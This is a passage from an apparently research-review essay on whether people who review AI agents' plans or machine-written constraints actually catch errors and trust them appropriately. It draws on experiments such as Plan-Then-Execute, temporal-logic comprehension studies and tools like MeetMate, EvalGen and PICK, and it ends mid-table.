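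If the agent asked the traveller to Lisbon when the workshop starts, the answer would probably save the trip by showing that the flight is on the wrong day. A question about whether the traveller prefers an aisle seat is just as easy to answer and might make them feel just as involved, but it wouldn't correct the date.

### Controls that do nothing

People who value an edit button they hardly use might value it even if it did nothing. Kristen Vaccaro and colleagues tested this idea in *The illusion of control* (2018). They gave people a Twitter feed with a slider for choosing how popular the posts should be. In one version, the slider only shuffled the feed. People with this placebo slider were about one point more satisfied, on a seven-point scale, than people with no slider.

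In her dissertation, *Configuration and control in social media systems*, Vaccaro (2020) concluded that control settings improve satisfaction whether or not they work. But she also found that users used improvised methods rather than the settings to get the posts they wanted.

*Placebo Effect of Control Settings in Feeds Are Not Always Strong* (Hsu, Koshy and colleagues, including Vaccaro, 2025) found a much weaker effect in a larger experiment. The 762 US adults in the experiment browsed a feed for a minute with either no control, a working slider, a placebo slider or a button that only swapped the first two threads. The largest difference in satisfaction between any two groups was about 0.13 points on a seven-point scale. A follow-up with 123 Twitter users, closer to the original design, also found little effect.

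Hsu and colleagues suggest that the original slider was not a true placebo. Participants in the 2018 study saw ten posts at a time, so even a slider that shuffled the feed let them see more posts. In the new study, participants could see more by scrolling.

The experiment also tested whether having a setting makes people feel more in control even if they don't use it. In the main sample, it did not. Only about 30% of those with a slider used it, and only they showed any benefit. Using the placebo slider raised the estimated probability of feeling in control from 8% to 12%. Among the Twitter users in the follow-up, people who left the slider alone reported more control than people without one, but were no more satisfied with the feed. Hsu and colleagues consider the evidence on unused controls inconclusive. They suspect that participants understood the question differently, some reporting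 that they could have changed the feed and others that they had.

Other research also suggests that people are not easily misled into feeling in control. *Does Choice Cause an Illusion of Control?* reports 17 experiments with 10,825 participants, some of whom chose between options that were effectively the same, such as lottery tickets with equal odds. Having a choice rarely made people feel more likely to get the outcome they wanted unless it improved their chances. Some changes increase both people's control and their feeling of control. In *Am I in Control?*, a laboratory study of TikTok's feed, Monge Roffarello and De Luca (2026) found that people felt more agency when they had to start videos themselves than when the videos played automatically.

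The placebo studies therefore show that a control can feel effective when it isn't, but they give little reason to think that this happens often or strongly. They also measured reactions to a feed that people were browsing for amusement, whereas a traveller who changes a flight date wants a specific result and will eventually find out whether they got it.

### When an unused option is real control

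Kumar and colleagues defend the edit button even though few people used it. They argue that "control without action" has value in itself, because it can improve how people experience working with an agent even if the output stays the same. They cite a 2024 study by Kazemitabaar and colleagues, one of whom also worked on the spreadsheet study. It tested tools that let people edit the steps and assumptions of an AI-assisted data analysis. Participants felt more in control with these tools, but their task performance was no different.

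A stronger defence is that people can have control over a plan without editing it, whether or not they feel in control. Suppose the Lisbon agent had proposed a flight on 10 March, and the traveller had checked the date against the workshop programme, found it correct and accepted the plan unchanged. They would have had as much control over the date as someone who corrected it, because they would have changed it if it had been wrong. A low rate of editing may therefore mean only that the plans were good. In the Excel study, the agent also could not change the workbook until the user pressed the button, so every participant had a real veto.

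On this view, a user has actual control if they would have noticed a problem with the plan and been able to change it, and the agent would have followed the change. The placebo slider failed only the last condition, because people could see it and move it, but moving it did not change the popularity of the posts. The Lisbon traveller who never looks up the opening time fails the first condition, and a better edit button would not help them notice a mistake.

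The spreadsheet study shows that people could change the plan, but not whether they would have noticed a bad step, because the tasks were open-ended and the researchers planted no errors. It also does not report how faithfully the agent carried out the few edits people made. An agent may ignore an edit, as some Magentic-UI users complained. To measure actual control, researchers would have to put a known error into the plan, then record whether the user corrects it and whether the correction appears in the result.

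### Why the feeling is poor evidence

The 153 respondents to the chatbot survey in *Verification Without Distrust* reported more satisfaction than perceived control. They also answered questions about their habits and preferences. Most were students, and nearly all used chatbots at least weekly. The table shows how strongly each habit or preference correlated with feeling in control, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

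| Habit or preference | Correlation with perceived control |
|---|---|
| Feeling comfortable telling the chatbot when it is wrong | 0.30 |
| Asking it to rephrase or improve an answer | 0.22 |
| Preferring to approve its actions before it takes them | 0.19 |
| Double-checking information before acting on it | 0.06 |

These correlations are weak, each item was a single question, and a survey like this cannot establish causes. People who already feel in control may be more willing to correct a chatbot. Still, the pattern fits the spreadsheet study, where people who liked to refine their work valued being able to change it as they went. Telling a system what to do seems to bring a stronger sense of control than checking what it has done, but checking is what would reveal the wrong date on the Lisbon plan.

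Together, the studies suggest that people feel more in control when a system asks what they want and when they can change something and see the result. Knowing that they could make a change may also help, but the evidence is mixed. A system can provide all of this and still produce a wrong plan, because it can ask about minor details and make every edit to them correctly while leaving a serious mistake elsewhere in the plan.

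Feeling in control is also a poor indicator of how much a person can change. In the second forecasting experiment, cutting the permitted adjustment from ten percentiles to two made no detectable difference to how many people chose the model. A company that wanted users to accept more plans could therefore get most of the increase by allowing only very small edits, and a high rating for perceived control would not show how small they were.

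People can also have more control than they feel they have. A spending limit that the payment service enforces gives the traveller real control over every booking. But the traveller may hardly feel in control, because they don't see the limit or have to respond to it unless the agent tries to exceed it.

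## Does reviewing a plan lead to better-placed trust and better results?

People can feel in control of a plan that is wrong, so a harder test of a review step is whether it helps them trust the right plans and get better results. *Plan-Then-Execute* is the largest experiment on both questions. Gaole He and colleagues gave 248 people an agent for everyday tasks such as booking flights. Contrary to the researchers' expectations, neither editing the agent's plan nor supervising its actions consistently led people to place their trust more accurately or get better results.

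### Six tasks and four ways of working

Every participant did the same six tasks, in random order, with an agent that ran on GPT-3.5 Turbo. Three of the agent's plans were flawed.

| Task | Request | Flaw in the agent's plan | Plan score (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Currency | Buy €10,000, then sell $5,000 | One step contains both transactions | 2 |
| 2. Credit card | Check the debt, repay $12,000, look up coming bills | No step finds the full card number | 3 |
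| 3. TV repair | Book a repair for 6 pm tomorrow | The last step matches none of the agent's tools | 3 |
| 4. Alarm | Set 7:30 am on weekdays, but move Thursday's alarm to 8 pm | None | 5 |
| 5. Flights | London to Amsterdam tomorrow morning, back in the evening | None | 5 |
| 6. Japan trip | Plan a week of sights, with hotels under ¥10,000 a night | None | 5 |

The researchers divided participants into four groups of 60 to 64 people. One group accepted the agent's plan and actions, one edited the plan, one supervised the actions, and one edited the plan and supervised the actions. The tasks were simulated, so the agent did not move any real money.

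Each plan was a numbered outline, and the agent turned each main step into exactly one action. Step 2 of the currency plan was "Conduct foreign exchange transactions", with the purchase of euros under 2.1 and the sale of dollars under 2.2, so the agent bought the euros but never sold the dollars. Participants in the editing groups could rewrite the text, add or delete steps, or split one step into two. Splitting step 2 would have fixed the currency plan, and a tutorial had explained that each main step produced only one action.

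Participants who supervised the agent saw each action, with its arguments, before the agent took it. They could let the action proceed, write feedback and have the agent try again, or choose an action and fill in the arguments themselves.

The researchers scored every final plan on this scale:

- **1:** the plan leaves out part of the request
- **2:** it covers the request but breaks the format, for instance by putting two actions in one step
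- **3:** at least one step calls for the wrong action
- **4:** the actions are right, but details are missing or wrong
- **5:** the plan covers the whole request with all the necessary details

They also recorded whether the agent's actions produced a correct result, and ignored harmless extras such as an additional flight search.

### How often trust matched the plan

Participants answered yes or no when asked whether they trusted the plan to produce a correct outcome. For one person and one plan with score *q*, the researchers calculated calibrated trust as

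*CT* = *I*(the person trusts the plan and *q* = 5) + *I*(the person distrusts the plan and *q* < 5)

where *I* is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if it is false. A person therefore gets 1 for trusting a top-quality plan or distrusting a lesser one, and 0 otherwise.

The currency plan, for example, scored 2, so people who could not edit it got 1 only if they distrusted it. The group that accepted everything averaged 0.11, which means that about 7 of the 63 people distrusted the plan and 56 trusted it. Participants in the editing groups could also get 1 by repairing the plan completely and then trusting it. If they split the step but left out a necessary detail, the plan would score 4 and they would get 0 for trusting it. The editing groups averaged 0.13 without supervision and 0.27 with it.

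The average score across all six tasks was 0.50 or 0.51 in every group. Average scores for single tasks ranged from 0.03 to 0.27 on the three tasks with flawed plans and from 0.75 to 0.97 on the other three. These differences suggest that participants tended to trust the plans whether or not they were flawed, rather than guessing. Because half of the original plans were flawed, a person who trusted all six would score 0.50.

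Where participants could not edit the plans, their scores measure how often they trusted the plans. The group that accepted everything trusted flawed plans about as often as correct ones (86% and 87% of the time, respectively).

The paper's abstract says that "users can easily mistrust the LLM agents with plans that seem plausible". "Mistrust" here means misplaced trust, not distrust as it usually does. Participants trusted plans that seemed plausible but were wrong.

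The measure has a weakness, because the researchers asked participants about the outcome but compared their answers with the quality of the plan. In the group that accepted everything, the credit-card plan scored only 3 for quality but led to a correct result 78% of the time, while the plan for Japan scored 5 and did so 6% of the time. Someone who expected the credit-card task to succeed therefore got 0 on the measure, despite usually being right, and someone who trusted the plan for Japan got 1, although the trip almost always came out wrong.

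He and colleagues also asked participants whether they trusted the execution and compared those answers with the actual results. Calibrated trust was higher by this measure, at 0.64 on average, but people who had supervised the agent did not score significantly better than people who had not.

### What editing and supervising changed

Of the 121 participants who had the editing tools, 104 used them to change at least one plan. Together they deleted steps 394 times, added steps 183 times and split steps 126 times.

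On average, editing made the plans slightly worse. The agent's original plans scored an average of 3.8, while those in the two editing groups scored 3.6 and 3.7, a statistically significant drop. Editing raised the currency plan's score from 2.0 to 2.3 in one group and 2.4 in the other, but lowered the scores of all three plans that had been correct. The table shows how often each task ended with a correct result.

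| Task | Accepted everything | Supervised only | Edited only | Edited and supervised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Currency | 0% | 0% | 10% | 13% |
| 2. Credit card | 78% | 72% | 66% | 75% |
| 3. TV repair | 44% | 42% | 36% | 52% |
| 4. Alarm | 95% | 89% | 75% | 82% |
| 5. Flights | 98% | 91% | 92% | 90% |
| 6. Japan trip | 6% | 23% | 3% | 22% |
| Average | 54% | 53% | 47% | 56% |

Editing the plan significantly improved results on the currency task, which couldn't be completed without splitting the step. It significantly worsened results on the alarm task, where the agent's plan had been correct.

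The paper counts edits by type but does not report which ones spoiled the alarm plan, and some of those may have been sensible. The plan cancelled Thursday's alarm in one step and set the new one in another. A person who combined these steps as "move Thursday's alarm to 8 pm" would have written a clear instruction, but the agent would have carried out only half of it. Another participant might have thought 8 pm was a mistake and changed it to 8 am, which would have counted as an error.

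The harm may also be larger than reported, because the researchers excluded as outliers four people who had produced low-quality plans for more than three of the six tasks.

Supervision helped most on the trip to Japan. The agent generated several itineraries and then usually selected one that did not match the request, but people who supervised it could choose another. They got a correct result 22% or 23% of the time, compared with 3% or 6% for people who did not supervise it. Most supervisors still failed, for example by accepting the wrong itinerary.

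| What the researchers expected | What they found |
|---|---|
| Editing plans improves calibrated trust in them | Not supported. The only significant difference was on the alarm task, where editing made it worse |
| Editing plans improves results | Not supported. Results improved on the currency task and worsened on the alarm task |
| Supervising actions improves calibrated trust in the outcome | Not supported. There was no significant difference |
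| Supervising actions improves results | Not supported overall. The only significant improvement was on the trip to Japan |

For the last two comparisons, the researchers left out cases where editing had made the plan worse. Even without these cases, supervision did not bring a consistent improvement.

Editing also raised mental demand, time pressure and frustration, and supervision took more effort. People who edited plans were less confident in them than people who accepted them unchanged, and supervision similarly lowered confidence in the execution. Lower confidence might have been useful if it had mainly affected flawed plans, but calibrated trust did not improve.

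Some design advice goes further than these results support. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (2025), a guide for developers, cites the experiment to recommend automatic planning with user involvement in execution. This combination produced correct results 53% of the time in the experiment, compared with 54% when users were not involved at all.

*When Should Users Check?* (2025) provides better support for stepwise supervision. In its study of 48 people, participants finished tasks 13.54% faster when they confirmed the agent's work at intermediate points than when they confirmed it only at the end, and 81% preferred the intermediate checks. The faster times do not show that participants caught more errors.

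### When editing does more harm than good

Whether editing pays depends on how good the plans were to begin with. Let *g* be the share of plans that would succeed if people left them alone. Let *r* be the chance that editing rescues a plan that would have failed, and *s* the chance that it spoils a plan that would have succeeded. Editing then changes the overall success rate by

(1 − *g*)*r* − *gs*

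which is positive only if *g* is below *r*/(*r* + *s*).

The currency and alarm tasks give rough values for *r* and *s*. Among people who edited without supervising, editing rescued the currency task 10% of the time, so *r* is about 0.1. Success on the alarm task fell from 95% to 75%, so *s* is about 0.2. With these values, editing improves results only if fewer than a third of the plans were good before editing. For people who also supervised the agent, the same calculation gives a limit of about 60%. These two tasks showed the clearest effects of editing, so the numbers illustrate the trade-off and are not estimates for plans in general.

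As models improve, reviewers have fewer bad plans to fix and more good ones to spoil. If 95% of an agent's plans would succeed unchanged, review raises the success rate only if the reviewer is more than 19 times as likely to fix a bad plan as to spoil a good one. But the formula counts all failures equally, and a user might accept several wrongly set alarms to prevent one wrong transfer of €10,000.

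Research on other kinds of work with AI has found a similar pattern. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) summarises a 2024 meta-analysis by Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues, which covered 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone. The combination outperformed the person by 0.46 standard deviations when the person was better alone, but did worse than the AI by 0.54 when the AI was better alone. A person who edits a plan from a stronger planner is in the second situation, unless they have information that the planner lacks.

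### Which results depend on the model?

GPT-3.5 Turbo, a model from 2023, made many mistakes that had nothing to do with the plan. The agent got the task wrong in 235 of the 717 cases where it worked from a plan with the top score. Nearly all these failures occurred because the agent used wrong arguments or couldn't produce any valid action. Supervision therefore had many mistakes to correct, and a more reliable model would leave it fewer.

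The flaws in the three plans also depended on the limits of the software. A current agent can make several tool calls for one step, so it could buy the euros and sell the dollars without anyone splitting the step. It could also look up a full card number from the last five digits and tell the user a reservation number without a tool.

The rigid format also affects how the trust results should be interpreted. Anyone who reads the currency plan as ordinary English will find both transactions in it, with the right amounts. Participants who trusted it had failed to apply a rule about how this agent read outlines, not overlooked a wrong number or a missing task. A cleaner test of reviewers would use errors that a careful reader could find by comparing the plan with the task. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) planted such errors in plans by GPT-4o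 to test prompts that make people question a plan.

The experiment shows little about errors of intent, such as the wrong date in the Lisbon plan, which users are best placed to catch. None of the three flaws was of this kind, and participants were carrying out requests that the researchers had given them, so they had no private knowledge that could have exposed such an error.

The participants were also paid crowd workers, who earned £8.10 an hour and a bonus of five pence for each top-quality plan and each correct result. People may check more carefully when they will be taking the flight themselves. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), a meta-analysis that updates itself as new studies of work with AI appear, found that crowd workers benefited less from AI than other participants did.

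The three tasks with flawed plans were also the ones that people in a small pilot study had rated as riskier, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of a flawed plan from the effect of a risky task. If risk makes people more careful, the extra care did not help them much here.

### Which results depend on the reviewer?

Researchers can study the reviewer separately by having people carry out the plans instead of an agent. In *A Good Plan is Hard to Find*, Balepur, Shu and colleagues (2025) asked 126 people to answer maths and trivia questions by following plans. Language models had written two plans for each of 300 questions. Participants chose the plan they expected to be more useful, and the software then gave them one of the two at random.

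Over 4,388 attempts, the researchers measured which plans helped people answer quickly and correctly. Some participants were simply better at the questions, so the researchers used item response theory, a method from educational testing that separates the ability of a person from the difficulty of a task. It models the chance of a correct answer as

*P* = σ(*a*(*θ* − *b*))

where *θ* is the person's skill, *b* is the difficulty of the question with that plan, *a* is how strongly success depends on skill, and σ is an S-shaped function that turns any number into a probability. A similar equation covers the time taken. Of the two plans for a question, the one with the lower *b* was the more helpful.

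People's preferences identified the more helpful plan less than 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Participants also did about equally well with the plans they had preferred and those they had not. No agent was involved, so an agent misreading the plan cannot explain these results. But the researchers had checked the plans for quality beforehand, so the study shows how hard it is to choose between two usable plans. Catching a plainly wrong plan may be easier.

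Chen and colleagues tested that more directly. Participants judged whether each of a robot's plans for moving balls between rooms would put every ball in the right place. Some plans came from Fast Downward, a classical planner that searches through possible sequences of actions, and the rest came from GPT-4o. All the Fast Downward plans were correct, and the researchers arranged for half of the GPT-4o plans to be wrong.

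| Planner | Plans judged correctly, out of 2 | Trust on first seeing the plan (1 to 7) | Trust afterwards (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast Downward | 1.76 | 5.68 | 6.27 |
| GPT-4o | 1.52 | 3.97 | 3.85 |
| GPT-4o with explanation | 1.76 | Similar to GPT-4o | Similar to GPT-4o |
| GPT-4o with revision | 1.38 | 4.12 | 4.45 |

These participants could tell good plans from bad ones. Someone who accepted every GPT-4o plan would have judged one out of two correctly, and the participants averaged 1.52. To check a plan, they had to follow each ball from room to room, which is tedious but requires no information beyond what is on the screen and no knowledge of how software will interpret a step. They also trusted the classical planner much more than GPT-4o. Feedback may explain some of that difference, because participants learned after each of these plans whether it had been correct.

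Explanations raised the average number of correct judgements from 1.52 to 1.76 out of two, a statistically significant improvement, but barely affected trust. The researchers wrote the explanations themselves, and each one stated whether the plan was right, for example that it was wrong because the robot had not moved ball 4. Participants read the explanation before deciding, so the result shows only that people judge plans better when someone has already checked them accurately. Even then, they misjudged about one plan in eight. A language model's explanation of its own plan would not be guaranteed to be accurate.

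In the version with revision, participants chose one of two lines in the plan, and GPT-4o rewrote the plan from that line onwards. The revised plans were still correct only half the time, so better planning does not explain the slightly higher trust. The difference in trust was not statistically significant, and it comes from an uneven comparison. People who used plain GPT-4o gave their second rating just after learning whether the plan was right, and half the time it was wrong, whereas people who saw a revision were not told whether the plan was right. Before the feedback and revisions, the gap in trust was only 0.15 points.

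The pattern is still a reason for caution. Chen and colleagues suggest that people may have assumed a planner would correct its mistakes when given a chance to revise its plan, and so checked the new version less critically. Similarly, Zeyu He and colleagues found in their study of AMBIPOM that people trusted its automatic merge and split functions more as they gained experience with them. Later in the session, people also grew tired and began to accept plausible results without checking them. The researchers did not measure whether the functions deserved the additional trust.

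### What happens with newer agents?

People who review the work of newer agents can still end up with wrong results and misplaced trust, so weak models do not seem to be the whole problem. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) found this with Magentic-UI in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*. When twelve people ran three tasks at once, one of the nine completed pizza orders was wrong, as were five of ten recipe lists and ten of twelve comparisons of aquarium ticket prices.

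In a later study, twelve people checked answers that the agent had already produced. A redesigned display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped them find errors faster, but did not make them meaningfully more accurate. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right than they had been with the original display. The study was small and tested review of finished answers rather than plans, but as in *Plan-Then-Execute*, more support for reviewers did not make their trust more accurate.

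In the most recent study, Felder and colleagues tested coding agents running on Claude Sonnet 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Sixteen programmers each planned two new features for a bookmark manager, such as a way to restore deleted bookmarks. They planned one feature in the agent's ordinary plan mode and the other in Waypoint, which let them comment on individual parts of the plan and reject its assumptions. Agents then implemented all 32 accepted plans without help, and the researchers also ran the agent 16 times without a plan.

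All 48 implementations passed every test of the requested features, so the tests showed no benefit from review and no harm from the programmers' changes. But the tests were incomplete. One implementation passed them all even though the agent had stopped after the server code and left out the web and mobile changes in its plan. The tests could therefore have missed real differences between reviewed and unreviewed work.

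The effect on the reviewers was clearer. On five-point scales, they trusted Waypoint more than the ordinary plan mode (3.81 compared with 3.25) and were more willing to let the agent carry out the plan (3.88 compared with 3.38). Fifteen of the 16 said that Waypoint gave them a better understanding of what the agent would do. But they did not do significantly better on a three-question quiz about the code and the plan, which may have been too short to detect a modest improvement in understanding. Reviewing and revising took an average of 18 minutes with Waypoint and 8 with the ordinary plan mode.

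The extra trust may have been justified, since the agents passed the tests. The researchers did not plant any errors, so the study cannot show whether that trust would have fallen if a plan had been wrong. The study also compared two forms of review without including a group of programmers who worked with no review, so it cannot show how review itself affects trust.

Several of the programmers added requirements that were not in the original request and that a better model could not have supplied. One wanted the software to keep deleted bookmarks for 30 days and show how many days were left, and the agent built this. Tests of the original request gave no credit for such additions, just as the scoring in *Plan-Then-Execute* would have penalised a participant who changed a date to suit themselves.

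Without a plan to review, they might have asked for the same things after the agent started building, as people did in Kumar and colleagues' spreadsheet study.

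## Can people tell whether a machine-written constraint says what they meant?

In the tools described so far, a language model writes the plan. In others, the model writes only the constraints, and a conventional program called a *solver* searches for a plan that meets them. If the solver works correctly, nobody has to check the plan against the constraints, but the person still has to check that the constraints match what they meant.

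### What the solver guarantees

Lawless, Schoeffer and colleagues (2023), in *I Want It That Way*, built a meeting scheduler called MeetMate on this principle. The user types a wish into a chat, such as "I have to meet before 11am". A language model turns it into a short Python function that takes a possible meeting time and returns 1 if the time satisfies the wish and 0 if it doesn't. The model also gives each constraint a place in a ranked list, which the software converts into weights. The solver then picks the time *t* with the highest score

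*w*₁*f*₁(*t*) + *w*₂*f*₂(*t*) + … + *w*ₙ*f*ₙ(*t*)

where *f*ᵢ is a constraint and *w*ᵢ its weight. The weights ensure that a constraint higher on the list always takes precedence over those below it.

The solver finds the best time for these functions and weights, even if they don't express what the user wanted. Lawless and colleagues acknowledge that users can't see the ranked list or learn why a constraint got its rank. Users therefore can't check whether the translation prioritizes the right constraint when two conflict.

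This matters for the trip to Lisbon. Suppose the traveller has moved the outbound flight to 10 March and now needs three hotel nights, which cost €321. That leaves €279 for flights. Only two return tickets fit the dates. One leaves Amsterdam at 07:10 and costs €240, and the other leaves at 10:30 and costs €330. The traveller adds, "I would rather not fly early", and the model writes a rule that every plan must satisfy:

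departure time ≥ 09:00

The solver discards the 07:10 flight, finds that the other trip costs €651, and reports that no plan meets the constraints. The report is correct, but the traveller may conclude that €600 is too little, raise the limit, and pay €90 more to avoid a flight they would have accepted. If the limit had been €700 from the start, the solver would have returned the 10:30 flight without warning, and the traveller might never have learned that a cheaper one existed.

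A ranked list would solve the problem if the model ranked the budget above the departure time, because the solver would then choose the 07:10 flight. With the opposite ranking, the solver would choose the €651 trip and exceed the budget.

### Four translation errors

The same remark about flying early can go wrong in four ways:

| Error | What the model writes | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Missing constraint | Nothing about the departure time | The solver prefers a 06:00 flight to a 10:30 one that costs a euro more |
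| Preference made absolute | No plan may include a departure before 09:00 | The solver rejects the only trip under €600 |
| Wrong scope | The 09:00 limit also covers the flight home | The solver rejects an 08:30 flight home that the traveller would have taken |
| Wrong value | The limit is 09:00, but the traveller meant 07:00 | The solver treats the 07:10 flight as too early |

A wrong value is the easiest error to spot, because the number is on the screen. If a preference has been turned into a requirement, users can see the change only if the display separates the two. A wrong scope is often hard to see because the rule doesn't state its scope. "Departure time ≥ 09:00" does not specify which flight it covers, although the software applies it to one or both. When a constraint is missing, there is nothing to read, so the reviewer has to remember the request to notice the omission. The original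 Lisbon plan had this flaw as well as a wrong date, since none of its three constraints required the traveller to arrive before the workshop opened.

### How well people judge formal rules

Researchers often describe constraints written in formal logic as easy for people to interpret. *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) found 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that made this claim about temporal logic, which expresses rules about what happens over time. None of the papers had tested the claim on anyone but its authors.

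Siu and colleagues ran such a test with signal temporal logic (STL), a version that deals with changing quantities. In STL, G<sub>[0,30]</sub>(*d* > 1) means that the distance *d* stays above 1 at every step from 0 to 30. With F in place of G, the formula means that *d* exceeds 1 at some step in that period. The 62 participants, 13 of them familiar with formal methods, each judged 30 rules for a team playing capture the flag on a grid. Their main task was to determine whether every plan that obeyed the rule would win or, in the notation introduced earlier, whether every plan in *S(C)* was also in *A*. If not, they had to say whether the rule allowed a losing plan or was impossible to obey.

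Participants answered correctly 45% of the time on average. Half of the rules were valid, so someone who called every rule valid would have scored about 50%. Participants tended to approve rules, so they were usually right about valid rules and usually wrong about rules that allowed a loss. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may have stopped checking once they found one winning plan.

Familiarity with formal methods correlated weakly with accuracy (0.28), but participants who had it were highly confident in both their right and wrong answers. The researchers showed the rules as raw formulas, indented English text and decision trees. Participants tended to prefer the English, but the format made no significant difference to their accuracy.

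Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024), in *STL: Still Tricky Logic*, tested whether people would do better if they had to work through examples. The 55 participants each judged ten rules, this time choosing only between valid and invalid. Some first had to draw routes for the player that obeyed the rule. They needed three winning routes to call the rule valid, or one losing route to call it invalid. For one group, software also checked that each route obeyed the rule.

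| Group | Correct answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| No drawing | 62% | 20 minutes |
| Drawing | 66% | 36 minutes |
| Drawing, with routes checked | 67% | 40 minutes |

Participants took nearly twice as long or longer when they drew routes, but their accuracy did not differ significantly. The routes suggest why. When a rule was invalid, participants were more likely to have drawn routes that obeyed it when they answered wrongly than when they answered correctly. In those wrong answers, they had understood the rule well enough to draw three good examples, but the examples supported the wrong conclusion. Similarly, a traveller can't tell from three acceptable trips whether the constraints also allow a trip that arrives too late.

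Stating what a formula means is easier. In *Little Tricky Logic*, Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) studied linear temporal logic (LTL), which builds rules from terms such as "always", "eventually", "next" and "until". They collected common mistakes from a class of 90 students, then tested three more groups.

| Task | 57 students | 29 researchers | 11 students thinking aloud |
|---|---|---|---|
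| Putting a formula into English | 23% wrong | 15% wrong | 24% wrong |
| Writing a formula from English | 47% wrong | 28% wrong | 47% wrong |

The researchers, all of whom had encountered LTL before, did better than the students but still wrote more than a quarter of the formulas incorrectly. The most common mistake in writing formulas was to leave out "always", which made a rule meant to apply throughout apply only at the first moment. An agent with the rule "if the fare is below €240, alert me" would check the fare only once. In LTL, "watch the fare until it falls below €240" also requires the fare to fall below €240 eventually, and about half of the 57 students missed this kind of requirement when translating formulas into English.

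These experiments used different logics and different participants, so their scores are only roughly comparable, but they suggest that someone can paraphrase a rule correctly without seeing everything it permits. "Total ≤ €600" is much simpler than the rules in the STL experiments, and most travellers would read it correctly. They could still fail to notice a bad trip that satisfies it and every other rule on the screen.

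### High ratings and missing clauses

*From Law to Gherkin* (2025) used Claude and Llama models to turn food-safety regulations into Gherkin, a structured form of English that describes how software should behave in particular situations. Ten people made 120 assessments of the resulting specifications and rated them highly for clarity, relevance and completeness, but some also noted omitted clauses and invented details in their comments. A team that looked only at the ratings would have thought the specifications nearly complete.

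In *SpecSyn* (2026), 17 graduate students rated formal specifications of program functions. Their ratings of the model-written and reference specifications did not differ significantly. The model may have written good specifications, but the students didn't have to find errors, so the study does not show whether they would have noticed bad ones.

### Learning what one wants from the results

A translation can also be incomplete because the original request left out details. Before building MeetMate, Lawless and colleagues asked 64 employees of a large technology company to keep a diary of the meetings they scheduled in a week. Participants first wrote each request as if to a chat-based assistant. Of the 114 requests, 57% did not give the meeting's length and 28% did not give a time frame.

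The participants then saw times suggested by an ordinary calendar tool and responded with 211 further preferences. One needed a five-minute break between meetings, and another had to finish before picking up a child. Much of the relevant information was not in any calendar. When people later tried MeetMate, they again formed preferences while reacting to suggested times. Like Magentic-UI, MeetMate can prompt users only about gaps that its model detects, such as the date of a vacation when a user wants to meet "before I leave for vacation".

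Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, observed the same process among people writing automatic checks for a language model's output. In their tool, EvalGen, GPT-4 proposes criteria, which the user can edit. A model then writes several checks for each criterion, as Python code or as instructions for another model. Meanwhile, the user grades sample outputs as good or bad, and EvalGen keeps the check for each criterion that best agrees with the grades. Nine professionals who work with language models tried it on a task that involved extracting names from 100 tweets.

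People needed criteria to grade outputs, but grading led them to change those criteria, which Shankar and colleagues call *criteria drift*. Two participants first required every extracted name to be a proper noun. After seeing more outputs, they wanted to require only that most were. The participants themselves had turned a preference into an absolute rule, without any mistranslation by a model.

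Other disagreements came from the wording of the criteria. All nine participants had a criterion against hashtags in the output. One meant that the model should not extract Nike at all from a tweet containing "#Nike", while another wanted the name without the symbol. EvalGen generated the same code for both, which looked for the "#" character and so suited only the second. More grading could not help the first participant, because every version of the check was based on the same misreading. The nine participants' ratings of whether the checks agreed with their grades ranged from 1 to 6 on a seven-point scale.

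It is hard to tell whether drift is an improvement. The participants who relaxed the proper-noun rule may have discovered what they wanted, or they may have lowered their standards to what the model could deliver. Either way, people who approve constraints only once, at the start, may do so too early, as they may with plans. The Lisbon traveller may not know how much they mind a 07:10 departure until they see that the alternative costs €90 more.

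### Putting the rule back into words

The simplest aid is to have the model restate each constraint in plain language. A restatement such as "Both flights must leave at 09:00 or later, even if no trip under €600 remains" would show the rule's scope and value, and that it is absolute. A vaguer one, such as "You prefer to leave after nine", would sound closer to the request but hide the error.

A restatement can also repeat the mistake it is supposed to expose. If a model misinterprets "until" when it writes a rule, it may make the same error when it explains the rule, so the explanation will match the request even though the rule does not. *Meaningful Human-in-the-Loop Checking of GenAI Synthesis for Restricted Languages* (Prasad, Austen and colleagues, 2026) raises a similar objection to tools in which one model checks another's output. If both models make the same error, the check will pass,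 and neither model can detect that the user's description was wrong.

English is ambiguous too. Greenman and colleagues asked participants to formalise statements about coloured lights, including "Blue will turn on". The researchers meant that the blue light is on now or comes on later. Some participants wrote a rule requiring the light to be off first, which the researchers accepted as a reasonable reading. A user and a model could agree on that sentence but interpret it differently.

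Software can avoid the model's translation mistakes by replacing each logical symbol with a fixed English phrase. Siu and colleagues' experiment used this kind of translation for its English format, which did not significantly improve accuracy.

### Judging cases instead of rules

People can also check a rule by looking at cases that it accepts and rejects, but choosing informative cases is difficult. Prasad and colleagues built a tool called PICK that obtains several versions of a rule, usually about four, and looks for cases that some versions accept and others reject. The user accepts or rejects each case without having to read the rules.

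Each time the user accepts or rejects a case, PICK counts a vote against every version that disagrees. It normally eliminates a version after two votes against it, so that a single mistake does not remove the right one. PICK can also eliminate every version, which shows the user that either the model misunderstood, the request was unclear or their own answers were inconsistent.

Suppose one version of the 09:00 rule for the Lisbon trip covers only the outbound flight and another covers both flights. A trip that leaves Amsterdam at 10:30 and Lisbon at 08:30 satisfies only the first version, so the traveller's yes or no to that trip would show which one they meant. To find out whether the limit is absolute, the tool could show the 07:10 trip for €561 and explain that the next departure would bring the total to €651.

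Prasad and colleagues tested PICK with crowd workers, in groups of 50. The tasks involved either regular expressions, which are patterns that define acceptable text, such as a valid time, or policies that determine who may view or change a document. One group chose a rule from a list of candidates. A second group judged cases with the list visible, and a third judged cases without it.

| Task | Chose from the list | Judged cases, list visible | Judged cases, list hidden |
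|---|---|---|---|
| *Text patterns* | | | |
| Words made of a and b | 22% | 60% | 72% |
| Times | 62% | 66% | 84% |
| Dates (no correct candidate) | 26% | 70% | 66% |
| Variable names | 50% | 58% | 58% |
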